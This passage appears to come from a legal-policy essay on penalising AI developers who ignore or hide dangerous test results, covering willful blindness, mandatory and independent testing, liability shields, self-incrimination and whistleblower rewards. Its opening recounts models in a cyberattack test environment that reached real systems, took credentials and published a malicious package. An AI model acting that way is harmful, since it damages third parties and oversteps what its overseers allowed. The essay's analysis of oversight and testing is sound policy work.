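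The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, and their instructions stated that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. In one intrusion, a model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The two organizations Anthropic had been able to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

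The earliest of these incidents dated to April, so the evidence had been in the files for up to about three months. The July review also missed a batch of transcripts. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic came across the batch in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth intrusion, from January. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more intrusions.

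Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic avoided looking, but a law based on knowledge would have treated it the same as a company that did. Even the rule that combines what different employees know would not have helped a prosecutor, because apparently no employee knew. The intrusions also relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so they might not have counted as a qualifying finding about the models' abilities.

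The episode gives some reason to think that a law could require developers to search their test records regularly without burdening them much. Anthropic found the first three cases within about a day of starting its search, and Infosecurity Magazine says it used AI agents. But Anthropic published its results when no proceeding offense existed. Its lawyers might have given different advice if the review could have exposed executives to prison.

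### Willful blindness

The leading modern statement of the federal rule on willful blindness comes from a civil patent case about a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech Appliances, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents but didn't tell him about the copying, and he didn't find SEB's patent.

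In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the willful blindness of Pentalpha, a defendant, was equivalent to knowledge. Under the test the Court drew from criminal law, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it, so disregarding a known risk isn't enough.

The developer in the example would not meet the first requirement, since a 10 percent chance is not a high probability. The doctrine fits much better if the company is training the successor to a model that already has the capability. Even then, a prosecutor must prove a deliberate action. Canceling a scheduled test or telling evaluators not to report a score would qualify, but never ordering a test might not. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), a federal appeals court reversed the conviction of a landlord who had rented a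 house to gamblers, because failing to investigate was different from acting to avoid the truth.

The illustrative clause creates another difficulty because it requires knowledge of a finding. An executive can be willfully blind to a report that she leaves unopened on her desk, but not to one that nobody has written. One more sentence would help:

> A person is treated as knowing of a qualifying finding if they believe that a covered model probably has a listed capability and they act to prevent or delay a test or written determination that could confirm it.

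This sentence would cover an executive who told her staff not to put a result in writing, but not one who sincerely thought the model was probably harmless and saved money by not checking. Treating the second executive as if she knew the model was dangerous would turn carelessness into a knowledge offense. She should face a separate, lesser charge for failing to test.

### Requiring the test

A separate duty to test gives developers a reason to look for dangerous capabilities whether or not they suspect any. The law could forbid release, or internal use beyond testing, until the developer had filed a test report. The agency would then notice a missing report before a public release, which is much easier than discovering afterwards that a company had concealed one. A company that skips the report should face a large fine, and only people who knowingly falsify it or evade the duty should face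 prison.

Requiring a *good* test is harder. Suppose the developer in the example runs a token test that costs $1 million and never finds anything. Releasing the model is then worth $979 million, $84 million more than an honest test is worth under a full-stop rule. A penalty for not testing would therefore mainly lead that developer to run the token test.

A detailed standard can help, but only with the dangers its drafters thought of. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers had to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test how a mattress resisted a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic. An AI standard would need frequent revision, and should specify how much effort developers must put into elicitation as well as which tasks they must test.

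Outside evaluators have less reason to want a reassuring result, unless the developer chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that normally hired their own pollution auditors. Under that system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. The researchers randomly selected a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in that group were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

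An AI agency could copy all three changes. But repeating an evaluation of a frontier model is harder than repeating a smoke measurement, and few organizations can do it. Random assignment is also less useful if two of the five available evaluators lack the skill to test for biological risks. Until there are more qualified evaluators, the agency might have to do some of the repeat testing itself.

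Some legislators would reward testing by protecting developers from lawsuits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as introduced in February 2026, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, if it had published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a summary of its test results. The protection would not cover harms the developer caused intentionally or recklessly.

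The shield could reward weak testing. If the token test in the example were enough to earn it, the developer would pay no damages and the release would be worth $999 million, more than after an honest test with safeguards. But a developer that tested well and released the model despite a bad result might lose the shield for recklessness. The bill would also waive both publication requirements if the developer didn't reasonably foresee a material difference from a model it had already evaluated. That gives developers a reason to assume a successor is no more dangerous instead of checking.

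### Reporting without confessing

Protecting developers that report promptly would barely weaken a proceeding offense, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability, stops and tells the agency has committed no crime. The statute could say so expressly. It could also reduce fines for companies that report late, as the chemical amnesty did, but by less for each week of delay, so that developers have less reason to wait and see whether anyone finds out. The finding might still help people suing the developer for damages. Protecting the developer completely from those suits would be a mistake, because the prospect of paying damages is one of its reasons to test.

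American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, and an individual's privilege does little to protect company records. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him personally. Prosecutors may use the records against him but may not tell the jury that he produced them. English law lets companies claim the privilege.

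The agency could therefore demand an American developer's test reports, logs and messages without granting immunity. But if the chief executive's answer might incriminate her, the agency would have to grant her immunity before it could make her explain what she had understood from them. Existing documents have less protection than new testimony, which is another reason to require developers to keep records at the time of the test.

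A duty to report is constitutionally weaker if the law makes what must be reported a crime. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a gambler for refusing to register and pay a tax on bets, because registering would have helped prosecutors convict him of illegal gambling. A ban on possessing a dangerous model would raise a similar problem if it also required individuals to report having one. An offense of proceeding after a dangerous capability is found avoids this problem for individuals who report at once.

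For people who report late, Congress could borrow from the law on oil spills. Under the Clean Water Act, the person in charge of a ship or facility must immediately notify the government of a spill or face up to five years in prison. Prosecutors can't use the notification against a "natural person" in a criminal case, except for perjury or a false statement, but they can use it against a company. Under a similar rule, an executive who reported on day 55 would have the same protection, though prosecutors could still charge her using other evidence, such as the company's logs.

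### Employees who know

Employees are the best check on a company that conceals results, since several of them usually know about a test. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17 percent of them. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, the figure was 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said that after coming forward they were fired, quit under pressure or lost significant responsibilities.

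An AI law could offer employees a similar reward, paid out of the company's fine, and protect them from dismissal. A reward makes detection more likely, which matters more than the size of the fine if a company thinks nobody will learn of the test. It would also attract some mistaken or exaggerated reports, so the agency would need people able to judge them. Confidentiality agreements shouldn't prevent an employee from giving the agency a test report, although the law could forbid her to publish instructions for making a weapon.

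Even without a test score, an employee can report that a manager canceled a biological test, chose an easier one or told the team to discuss the results only by phone. That information is useful only if the law requires developers to run the test and keep a record of it. An engineer who knows that her company skipped a required test can point to a specific violation, even if she has no idea what the model can do.
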